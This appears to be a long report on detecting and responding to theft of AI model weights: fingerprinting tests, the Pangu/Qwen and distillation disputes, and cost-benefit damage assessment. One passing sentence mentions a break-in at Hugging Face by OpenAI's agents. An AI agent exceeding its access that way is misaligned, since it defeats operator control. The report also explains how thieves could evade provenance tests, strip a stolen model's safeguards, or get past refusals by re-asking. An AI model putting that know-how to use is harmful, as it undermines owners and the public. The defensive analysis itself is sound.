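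A thief can defeat the simple test by shuffling the units, which changes their positions without changing the model's replies. The researchers therefore designed a second test. Each unit does two calculations and multiplies the results, so a thief must move both halves of a unit together. The test matches the units separately on each calculation and checks whether the two matchings agree. It still found the link after the researchers replaced and retrained any one of a model's 32 layers of this type. It has no mathematical guarantee against false alarms, but its results on the 141 unrelated pairs were spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be.

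Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, compare the numbers that each model stores for every token in its vocabulary. They tested their method and four others on a benchmark of models with known origins, setting each method to raise a false alarm on 1 per cent of unrelated pairs. The four others detected 37, 63, 94 and 99 per cent of the related pairs, and theirs detected all of them. However, they were evaluating their own method, and the benchmark's models had not been disguised in the ways that are hardest for it to detect.

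They also tried to hide a model's origin by adding random noise to these numbers. Their method still recognised the model when its score on a multiple-choice test had fallen almost to the level of guessing. However, when they gave a model a new vocabulary and retrained it, the method found no link after 1.6 billion tokens of training but found a clear one after 3.3 billion. They warn that an adversary could also hide a link from the first stage of their test with a more general mathematical transformation.

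Some p-values from these tests are smaller than 1 in 10^20,000, but they measure only the chance of a coincidental match. The chance that someone compared the wrong files or made a coding error is far larger.

### Testing a model through its replies

When a rival sells access but keeps its weights private, the developer can still use the order in which its own model saw its training data, which the rival shouldn't know. Models remember text from late in training better than text from early on. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), by some of the same Stanford researchers, tests many training examples to see whether a suspect model assigns higher probabilities to the later ones. Because developers shuffle their data at random, an unrelated model can show this pattern only by luck, even if it trained on the same text.

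The researchers tested more than 40 models that other people had fine-tuned (trained further for a particular purpose) from two openly documented families. The p-value was at most 1 in 100 million in all but six cases. The three weakest results came from models whose general language ability had deteriorated badly, so evading the test had come with a loss of quality. The pattern is faint, so the test needed about 100,000 tokens of queries for one family and 5 million for the other. It also gave low p-values when the suspect model returned only text instead of probabilities. The largest model tested had 12 billion parameters, about a hundredth the size of the biggest commercial models.

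*Stemma* (2026) describes another way to test for shared ancestry from text replies alone. The test assumes that the suspect's owner has not adapted the model or its interface to evade it, but a careful thief would do so.

A developer can also plant a marker, for example by training its model to answer a secret question with a random string. If the string has ten digits, an unrelated model has one chance in 10 billion of guessing it. Rare knowledge can serve as an unplanned marker. Zhang and Goldstein describe how the developers of the model MiniCPM suspected that another model, Llama3-V, was a copy, partly because Llama3-V could read rare inscriptions on ancient Chinese oracle bones. A marker has to be in place before the theft, and it stops working if a thief learns the question and blocks it.

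If the thief never lets anyone query the model, the developer may still be able to test text that the model wrote. Kuditipudi and colleagues reran the last part of a model's training several times with the data in a different order, and checked whether the original model assigned the text a higher probability than the reruns did. With 640 tokens from a 7-billion-parameter model, the median p-value was about 0.001. In experiments with very small models, the test stopped working after further training on about 1 per cent as much data as the original training used.

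A more basic problem with this test is that any paying customer can obtain text from a model already on sale, so the text is evidence of theft only if the model was never released. A rival's chatbot that gives suspicious answers may also be passing its users' questions to the developer's service. The developer can check for this by sending the chatbot an unusual question and searching its own logs for that question.

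### Innocent explanations

Four innocent explanations can make two models look related, and they affect the tests differently.

| Explanation | Would the weights match by position? | Would the replies be similar? | Would the training-order test find a link? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | No | Yes | Possibly |
| Same training data | No | Yes | No |
| Same open-source ancestor | Yes | Yes | Only if the tester uses the ancestor's training order |
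| Similar engineering choices | No | Somewhat | No |

General similarity between replies is the weakest evidence, because all four explanations can produce it. Zhu and colleagues found that one model's outputs differed more from those of its parent, Llama 2, than the outputs of two unrelated models did. A developer therefore can't infer much about the weights of a rival's chatbot from noticing that it has the same style and makes the same mistakes as the developer's own.

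Distillation makes the training-order test harder to interpret. The test can work on text alone only because a model's text carries faint traces of the order of its training. A rival's model trained on enough of this text might inherit some of the traces, even if the rival never had the weights. A planted marker better distinguishes theft from distillation, because a rival collecting replies would probably never have asked the secret question.

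A shared ancestor is the main innocent explanation for matching weights. Zhu and colleagues confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from Mistral, derived from Llama 2, which Meta had published for others to build on. If another company had also built on Llama 2, its weights would resemble Miqu's without any theft. The tester can check for this by comparing both models with well-known open models. Two models also match if their developers started from identical random numbers, which is possible if both used the same design, software and seed. A match also doesn't show which model was copied from the other, and Zhang and Goldstein say their method can't yet work out family trees.

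### When theft is rare

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 models from other companies, one of which derives from its stolen weights. The test flags 99 per cent of derived models and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. It will probably flag the derived model, but it will also flag about ten others, so a flagged model has only about a 9 per cent chance of being derived from the stolen weights.

A strict threshold can make chance matches rare, but it cannot distinguish theft from other kinds of relatedness. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 models, one of which derives from its stolen weights. If the test wrongly flags one unrelated model in a million, a flagged model is 99.9 per cent likely to be related to the developer's. But if five of the other models share an open-source ancestor with the developer's model, the test will correctly flag them as related too, and only one of the six flagged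 models will be stolen.

If a frontier developer trained its model from its own random start and never published it, a rival's model could not legitimately share an ancestor with it. A position-by-position match between the two models' weights would then be close to proof that the developer's weights had got out. It would not show who took them, because the rival might have bought them from someone else.

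Repeated testing also produces false alarms. A developer that compares one suspect with 20 of its own models, with a 1 per cent error rate per comparison, has up to an 18 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) deals with this by adding control models known to be unrelated to the suspect. Its test first finds which model the suspect most resembles, among the developer's models and the controls, and stops if that model is a control.

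### Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen

On 30 June 2025 the Chinese company Huawei published Pangu Pro MoE, a model it said it had trained from scratch on its own Ascend chips. Four days later a group calling itself HonestAGI posted an analysis claiming that Huawei had built the model by "upcycling" Qwen-2.5 14B, a smaller model from its competitor Alibaba. Upcycling means expanding an existing model into a larger one and continuing to train it.

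*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) measures how widely the weights vary in four parts of every layer, which gives four curves running from the first layer to the last. The curves for Pangu and Qwen had an average correlation of 0.927, where 1 would be a perfect match. Most pairs among the paper's twelve models scored between 0.3 and 0.7. The method also gave close matches for models that their developers had openly derived from others, including one that Alibaba had upcycled.

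Huawei's research division replied on 5 July that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" (The Star, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, 2025). zhangxinyue (2025) reported that HonestAGI had also pointed to a notice in Huawei's code reading "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team". Huawei said that it had used other open-source code in line with the usual standards (Yicai Global, *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*). That explains the notice, which shows that Huawei used Alibaba's code but doesn't establish that it used the weights.

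The statistics are stronger evidence than the notice, but weaker than the paper claims. Each curve has only one number per layer, and neighbouring layers tend to be similar, so two smooth curves can correlate highly by chance. Pairs within the Qwen family scored up to 0.9, which makes 0.927 look less extraordinary. The method also does not produce a valid p-value for the claim that two models are unrelated. However, it detected 99 per cent of related pairs in Zhang and Goldstein's benchmark, at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate. A connection between Pangu and Qwen is a serious possibility, but the correlation does not establish it.

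The paper weakened its case by accusing Huawei of "fabrication" and saying that the model's main contributors were probably aware of misconduct, which no comparison of weights could show. It also gave Pangu's training data as 13 trillion tokens in one place and 15 trillion in another. The anonymous author claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica. HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from GitHub, although The Decoder noted that an archived copy survived. These problems matter little, because both models' weights are public and anyone can repeat the comparison. A 2026 version of Zhang and Goldstein's paper listed Pangu among models of "unclear origin".

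If HonestAGI was right, Huawei misdescribed how it had made its model but stole no secrets, because Alibaba had already published Qwen-2.5 14B. Huawei could have provided much better evidence by releasing checkpoints from the start of training, since a model trained from scratch begins with random weights and one built from an existing model does not.

### The distillation accusations

OpenAI accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of distilling its models in January 2025, but did not publish its evidence. Anthropic made a more detailed accusation against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Of the 16 million exchanges Anthropic counted, more than 13 million came from MiniMax, 3.4 million from Moonshot and 150,000, or less than 1 per cent, from DeepSeek, the best-known of the three, according to the summary in *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek,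 Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale*.

In a June 2026 letter seen by Reuters, Anthropic accused Alibaba of a still larger campaign. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times, quoted a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder".

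On 30 September OpenAI accused Moonshot of distilling its models, Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*. OpenAI said that the campaign dated back to July and aimed to extract its models' hidden reasoning. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* reported that OpenAI found related activity across more than 15,000 users and linked a core group of them to people connected with Moonshot. Moonshot had earlier denied developing its models through distillation. The IBTimes UK article also described later reports, from anonymous sources, that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on GPT-6 Astra to train their newest models. Nobody had published server logs or training data to support those later reports.

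When US agencies repeated the charge in September, China's Ministry of Commerce called it "groundless" and described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies use too (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). That description is fair, and Anthropic itself calls distillation a widely used and legitimate method, but the ministry didn't address the fraudulent accounts in its reply. Reuters later reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that companies and universities openly used American models' answers to train their own (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, The Straits Times). These findings support the general claim but don't confirm any particular campaign.

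The developers can count the exchanges, but they can't see what the account holders did with the answers. They would also benefit commercially from restrictions on their competitors. The accusations show that somebody probably collected large numbers of answers, and make it plausible that Chinese developers trained on them. They provide no evidence that anyone had the weights. If anything, a rival that already had a model's weights would have little reason to open thousands of accounts to question it.

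Distillation makes a later theft harder to recognise. If many companies train on Claude's answers, many models will sound like Claude, and the likelihood ratio for this resemblance will fall towards 1.

### What a negative result is worth

If a rival publishes a model's weights and a good test finds no match, the developer can be fairly confident that the model does not derive from its own weights. The result is much weaker evidence that nobody stole the developer's weights, because a thief need never publish a model based on them.

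The formula for an empty search applies when the test finds no match. The detection coverage is the chance that a thief would release a model built on the weights, multiplied by the chance that the test would recognise it. Suppose the developer puts the chance of theft at 20 per cent after studying its logs and network traffic. If a commercial thief would release such a model 30 per cent of the time, and the test would recognise it 90 per cent of the time, the coverage is 27 per cent. Finding no match then lowers the estimated chance of theft to about 15 per cent. If the likely thief is an intelligence service that would release a model only 2 per cent of the time, the estimate stays at almost 20 per cent.

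A thief can also run the stolen model on private computers, generate as many answers as he likes, and train a new model on them from random weights. Zhu and colleagues' test would treat this distilled model as independent, because they define distilled models that way. The developer would find no suspicious accounts either, because the thief's questions never reached its servers. Even if the thief published the new model, comparing its weights with the developer's would show no match.

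## Estimating the damage and choosing a response to suspected weight theft

A developer may search its logs, measure its traffic and test its rivals' models, and still think there is a 20 per cent chance that someone has stolen its weights. It then has to estimate what a thief could do with them and decide which precautions are worth taking. An intelligence agency that suspects it has lost classified material has Directive 732 to follow, but a private AI developer has no equivalent.

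### Who could make the assessment

The directive doesn't normally apply to a commercial model's weights, because they aren't classified. For intelligence agencies inside larger departments, ODNI left other damage assessments to the departments' own policies. A theft could still fall under the directive if it also exposed classified material, such as a version of the model that an agency had trained on secret documents.

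Under the directive, the National Counterintelligence Executive shares lessons about security weaknesses and adversaries' methods with other agencies. But if a thief got into one AI company through a cloud provider that other AI companies also use, the directive would not require anyone to warn them.

Several organisations could do part of the work. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), could measure what a thief could do with the model. In July 2026, a week after the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, they published a preliminary assessment of its hacking ability (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). For comparison, they tested American models with the developers' outer safeguards switched off, which is close to how a thief would run them.

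Such tests can't show whether anyone took the weights. An assessor needs the developer's records for that, and CAISI has no power to demand them. In *After Mythos*, a May 2026 memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Rosen and Covino wrote that CAISI lacks the legal authority and resources for its mission. They wanted Congress to establish it in statute and give it at least $84 million a year. The Defense Department can obtain a contractor's evidence and assess the damage, but mainly for defence information. Outside evaluators such as METR need the developer's permission and work on terms it sets.

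Since 2025, several authors have proposed ways to fill parts of the gap. Rosen and Covino want the NSA to offer voluntary threat detection to companies that hold frontier weights. They also propose a council of security-cleared outside experts that the government could convene quickly to assess a threat. But the council would meet only when an incident crossed a defined severity threshold, and the severity of a suspected theft may be impossible to determine. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* would have an enlarged CAISI send rapid risk assessments directly to the President.

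*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a regime that deals better with uncertainty. Developers would write a "national security case" arguing that a model is safe to release. They would have to notify the government within 24 hours of an incident, meaning any event that weakens a claim in the case. If a developer had claimed that nobody outside the company could get the weights, 40 days of unauthorised access would weaken that claim whether or not the intruder copied anything. However, developers would write a case only before a public release, so an unreleased model might not have one.

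Unreleased models are also a weak point in current US arrangements. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, set up voluntary government testing for up to 30 days before a developer releases a powerful model to trusted partners. The America First Policy Institute wants developers to disclose any system at or above the state of the art, at any stage of development. If developers did so, an assessor would at least know what the most valuable stolen model could do.

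In the RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (2025), Mitch, Malone and colleagues compared four ways of governing developers' security. They judged that government-enforced standards, with inspections and the power to suspend operations, would do the most to stop foreign states but would also burden the industry most. A regulator enforcing such standards could require access to a developer's logs after an intrusion. Until one exists, the developer will probably have to lead its own damage assessment.

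### How long a stolen copy stays ahead

The harm from stolen weights depends on what the thief would have had without them. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so the best of these set a minimum. If they trail the best closed models by a constant lag, a stolen model loses its general advantage once an open model catches up with it:

remaining head start = lag − months since the stolen model's release

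Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones vary. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that open models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January, on an index that combines many tests. The average gap was 8 points, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart, so the conversion from points to months is rough.

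In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, four to seven months behind the frontier on hacking tasks. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on hacking.

Even for a single model, the answer depends on who chooses the tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro came out in April 2026.

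| Comparison | Lag of DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek's published test results | About 2 months |
| DeepSeek's own statement | 3 to 6 months |
| AISI, 70 short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| AISI, a long simulated attack | More than 7 months |
| CAISI, nine tests in five fields | About 8 months |

The statement comes from DeepSeek's technical paper, as quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. CAISI compared DeepSeek's results with its own. CAISI is a US government body and might like to find a large American lead, but it fixed its list of tests in advance and included two with unpublished questions, which a developer is unlikely to have trained on. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also suggests that public tests understate the gap, by almost a factor of two.

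Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, objects that a few of CAISI's tests heavily influence its overall score. It adds that both CAISI and Epoch AI run models in simple set-ups rather than in the coding tools that developers train them to use. Four to eight months seems a fair range, and an assessor should use both ends of it.

Suppose the developer that discovered an intruder in its weight store on 1 March 2027 kept two models there, one released on 1 December 2026 and a better one planned for release on 1 June 2027.

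| Model | Remaining head start, 4-month lag | Remaining head start, 8-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| Released on 1 December | 1 month | 5 months |
| Planned for 1 June | 7 months | 11 months |

A thief who took the weights on the first day of the intrusion would already have had them for 40 days, but the developer can only influence what happens next. The unreleased model is worth far more to the thief than a released one. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, in The Cipher Brief, argues that the theft of unreleased models is the main risk, and this difference in value supports that argument.

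Any thief can already use open models, and some have access to better ones. A rival laboratory with a nearly equal model would save less time than the table suggests. A paying customer can already use the released model and would gain mainly privacy and freedom from its safeguards. The developer should estimate the head start separately for each kind of thief it suspects.

### Why the months can understate the harm

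*AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that an adversary who stole weights could erase "potentially years of technological advantage". The estimates above suggest that years is too high for a single released model, but the harm could exceed the loss of a few months' advantage for four reasons.

A thief can remove a stolen model's safeguards. A developer can ban customers who misuse its model, but not someone who runs a stolen copy. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), stolen closed models would carry risks similar to those of open models, potentially without any of the measures that reduce them. Removing the safeguards raises the harm in each month of the head start, and some of that harm is permanent. It doesn't lengthen the head start, because users can strip the safeguards from open models too. AISI got round DeepSeek's occasional refusals by asking again. AISI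 describes the lag as time in which defenders can use the best closed models to prepare, and a theft removes that time.

An average lag can also hide a large gap in one dangerous ability. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 tested whether models could turn known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. The most capable models gained the ability to run their own code on the target in 20 of 41 cases on average, but Kimi K3 never did. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5.

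Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* likewise found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was a major advance in writing such attacks. AISI cautioned that its estimate of four to seven months did not predict whether open models would match the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The gap can also be smaller for a particular skill than it is overall. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched a December 2025 model overall and a February 2026 model on hacking. An assessor should therefore measure the lag in the abilities that could do the most harm.

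The thief might also use the stolen model for AI research. If it made his researchers 20 per cent faster, they would do six months' work in five, and his next model would arrive a month sooner. That gain would outlast the stolen copy's advantage. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that the American lead may be widening because American companies use AI to develop their next models. If so, open models will take longer to match the stolen one than they would if the lag stayed constant.

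The intruder may also have taken training methods, which an assessor should count as a separate loss. RAND identified 44 ways to attack such knowledge. A stolen method can improve every model the thief trains until he would have discovered it himself, so the head start it gives him depends little on how far open models lag behind.

### Why they can overstate it

The thief still has to pay to run the model. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) considers a future in which developers stop spending more on training but spend 100 times as much on running their models. A thief would then save only the cost of training, which falls by a factor of about four each year for a given level of ability. If the thief served as many users as the leading companies do, running the model would cost far more than training it.

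This argument holds up well for a thief who wants to launch a rival chatbot, but it is much less reassuring about a spy agency. AISI paid about $85 for each attempt at the long simulated attack with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, so a thousand attempts would cost about $85,000. A thief would need his own chips and would probably pay more, but the cost would hardly stop a government.

A thief also needs know-how. The stolen files don't come with the engineers who run them, and getting an unfamiliar design to work across many chips may take weeks or months, which would shorten the thief's head start. Uranium supply limited how much time stolen bomb plans could save the Soviet Union, and a shortage of chips or engineers would limit a thief in a similar way.

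An assessor should also subtract the harm that the thief could do with free models. In October 2026, Epoch AI researchers reported that GLM-5.3, a free model, could write working attacks for about $1,000 each by studying security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. A thief who did the same with stolen weights would add little to the danger, even though the attacks could be serious.

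### Why the developer cannot cancel a stolen copy

An agency can replace a stolen encryption key because it controls the messages that the key protects. Stolen weights don't depend on anything the developer controls, so the thief's copy will work exactly as before even if the developer trains a new model, deletes its own copy of the old one and changes every password. A court could order a known thief to delete his copy, but nobody could check that he had no others.

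The developer can still make the stolen copy less useful. If the model is good at finding flaws in software, the developer can give it to the makers of that software so they can fix the flaws first. Anthropic gave a limited group of defenders access to Mythos Preview through its Project Glasswing, and a developer that suspected a theft could start a similar program early. Stricter safeguards on the version it sells would not affect the thief, who doesn't need that version. The developer should still keep its existing safeguards, because one foreign agency having a copy is very different from everyone having one.

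| Response | Cost | Can the developer reverse it? | Evidence that would justify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserve logs and copies of affected machines | Low | Yes, but it can't recover evidence it failed to keep | Any credible sign of an intruder |
| Replace passwords and other credentials | Low to moderate; some services stop for a while | No need | A sign that the intruder used or could have read them |
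| Isolate the weight stores | Moderate; research and customer service slow down | Yes, within days | Evidence that the intruder reached a store or a machine connected to it |
| Tell the government | Little money, but possibly an official inquiry | No | Access to the weights of a model with dangerous abilities, even without signs of copying |
| Bring in outside assessors | Moderate; more people see company secrets | Partly; they can't forget what they saw | Doubt that the developer's own records can't settle, if the answer could change a costly decision |
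| Change release or safeguard plans | High | A delay, yes; a release of weights, no | A probability of theft above the action threshold |

The first three responses stop further losses and preserve evidence, so the developer should take them even if it thinks the weights are probably safe. Rebuilding a machine can erase traces of the intruder's actions, so investigators should copy the machine's memory and disks first. They should do this quickly, since OPM lost more documents while it watched its intruder.

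Telling the government can't be undone, but the developer may be the only one who knows that a dangerous model could be in foreign hands, so there is a strong case for telling it early, even where no law requires it. LawAI, a legal research group, thought it was unclear whether even the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents met every element of a reportable incident.

### A worked case

The expensive responses need a calculation. The figures in this example are invented. Suppose the developer is considering a $60 million program to help software makers fix flaws that the released model could find. If a thief has the model, the developer expects the program to prevent a fifth of the harm. It estimates that each month of the thief's head start causes $200 million of harm, including harm to other people. Assuming the eight-month lag, five months of the head start remain, so the total harm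 would be $1 billion.

The action threshold is 60 / (0.2 × 1,000), or 30 per cent. With a prior of 50 per cent and detection coverage of 25 per cent, the chance of theft after finding clean logs is 43 per cent, so on these inputs the program is worth its cost. It would save an average of 0.43 × 0.2 × 1,000, or about $86 million, for a cost of $60 million.

| Change to the starting case | Probability of theft | Average saving | Worth $60 million? |
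|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | $86 million | Yes |
| Prior of 20% | 16% | $32 million | No |
| Detection coverage of 50% | 33% | $67 million | Yes |
| Detection coverage of 75% | 20% | $40 million | No |
| Four-month lag, so a loss of $200 million | 43% | $17 million | No |
| Coverage of 75%, unreleased model, four-month lag | 20% | $56 million | No, narrowly |
| Coverage of 75%, unreleased model, eight-month lag | 20% | $88 million | Yes |

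The developer can also work out how far each input would have to move to change the decision. With the other inputs as in the starting case, the program stops being worthwhile if the prior is below about 36 per cent, if coverage is above 57 per cent, or if the lag is shorter than six and a half months. Published estimates of the lag fall on both sides of that threshold, with Epoch AI's at four months and CAISI's at eight. The developer and its critics could therefore agree about everything that happened on its network and still disagree about the program because they trust different estimates.

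The developer can use the same figures to decide whether to hire outside assessors. Suppose the assessors could obtain the cloud partner's traffic records for $3 million and raise the coverage from 25 to 75 per cent. There is a 29 per cent chance that they would find evidence of theft, in which case the developer would run the program for a net gain of $140 million. If they found nothing, the probability of theft would fall to 20 per cent and the developer would not run the program. The average gain is $40 million, or $37 million after paying the assessors, compared with $26 million from starting the program at once.

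That holds only if waiting does no harm. If the thief used the delay, and a later program therefore avoided 15 per cent of the harm instead of 20, the average gain would fall to $26 million before paying the assessors, and the developer should start the program immediately. A fast but incomplete investigation could therefore be worth more than a thorough one.

The result also depends on whose losses the developer counts. If only $50 million of the $200 million monthly loss falls on the company, its own loss is $250 million and the program would save it $21 million on average. A developer that considered only its shareholders would not pay for the program, although the public would gain from it. This is the strongest reason for a government to take part in the assessment, and perhaps to share the cost of the response.

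### The objection that the numbers are invented

Many people would distrust this calculation because the prior of 50 per cent is a guess and the monthly value of a head start is a worse one. Multiplying them produces a figure like $86 million, which looks like a measurement, and people forget where it came from once it appears in a briefing.

These criticisms are largely right about an estimate given as a single figure. Suppose the developer doesn't know which model the intruder reached, and would accept any prior from 20 to 80 per cent, any coverage from 25 to 75 per cent and any lag from four to eight months. The average saving could then range from about $2 million to $330 million. An assessor who reported $86 million without that range would mislead decision-makers.

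But a decision made without numbers still depends on guesses. An executive who decides to "wait for more evidence" has in effect judged that the probability of theft, or the harm, is too low to justify the program, and nobody can check that judgement if he never states it. The calculation at least shows which guesses matter. Here the developer could improve its decision most by finding out which model the intruder reached and obtaining the cloud partner's records. A more exact cost for the program would help much less.

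An assessor can reduce the danger of false precision by reporting the range and the break-even values. It also helps to ask investigators for the prior before they know what the responses would cost, so that they can't choose a prior that gives the answer they want.
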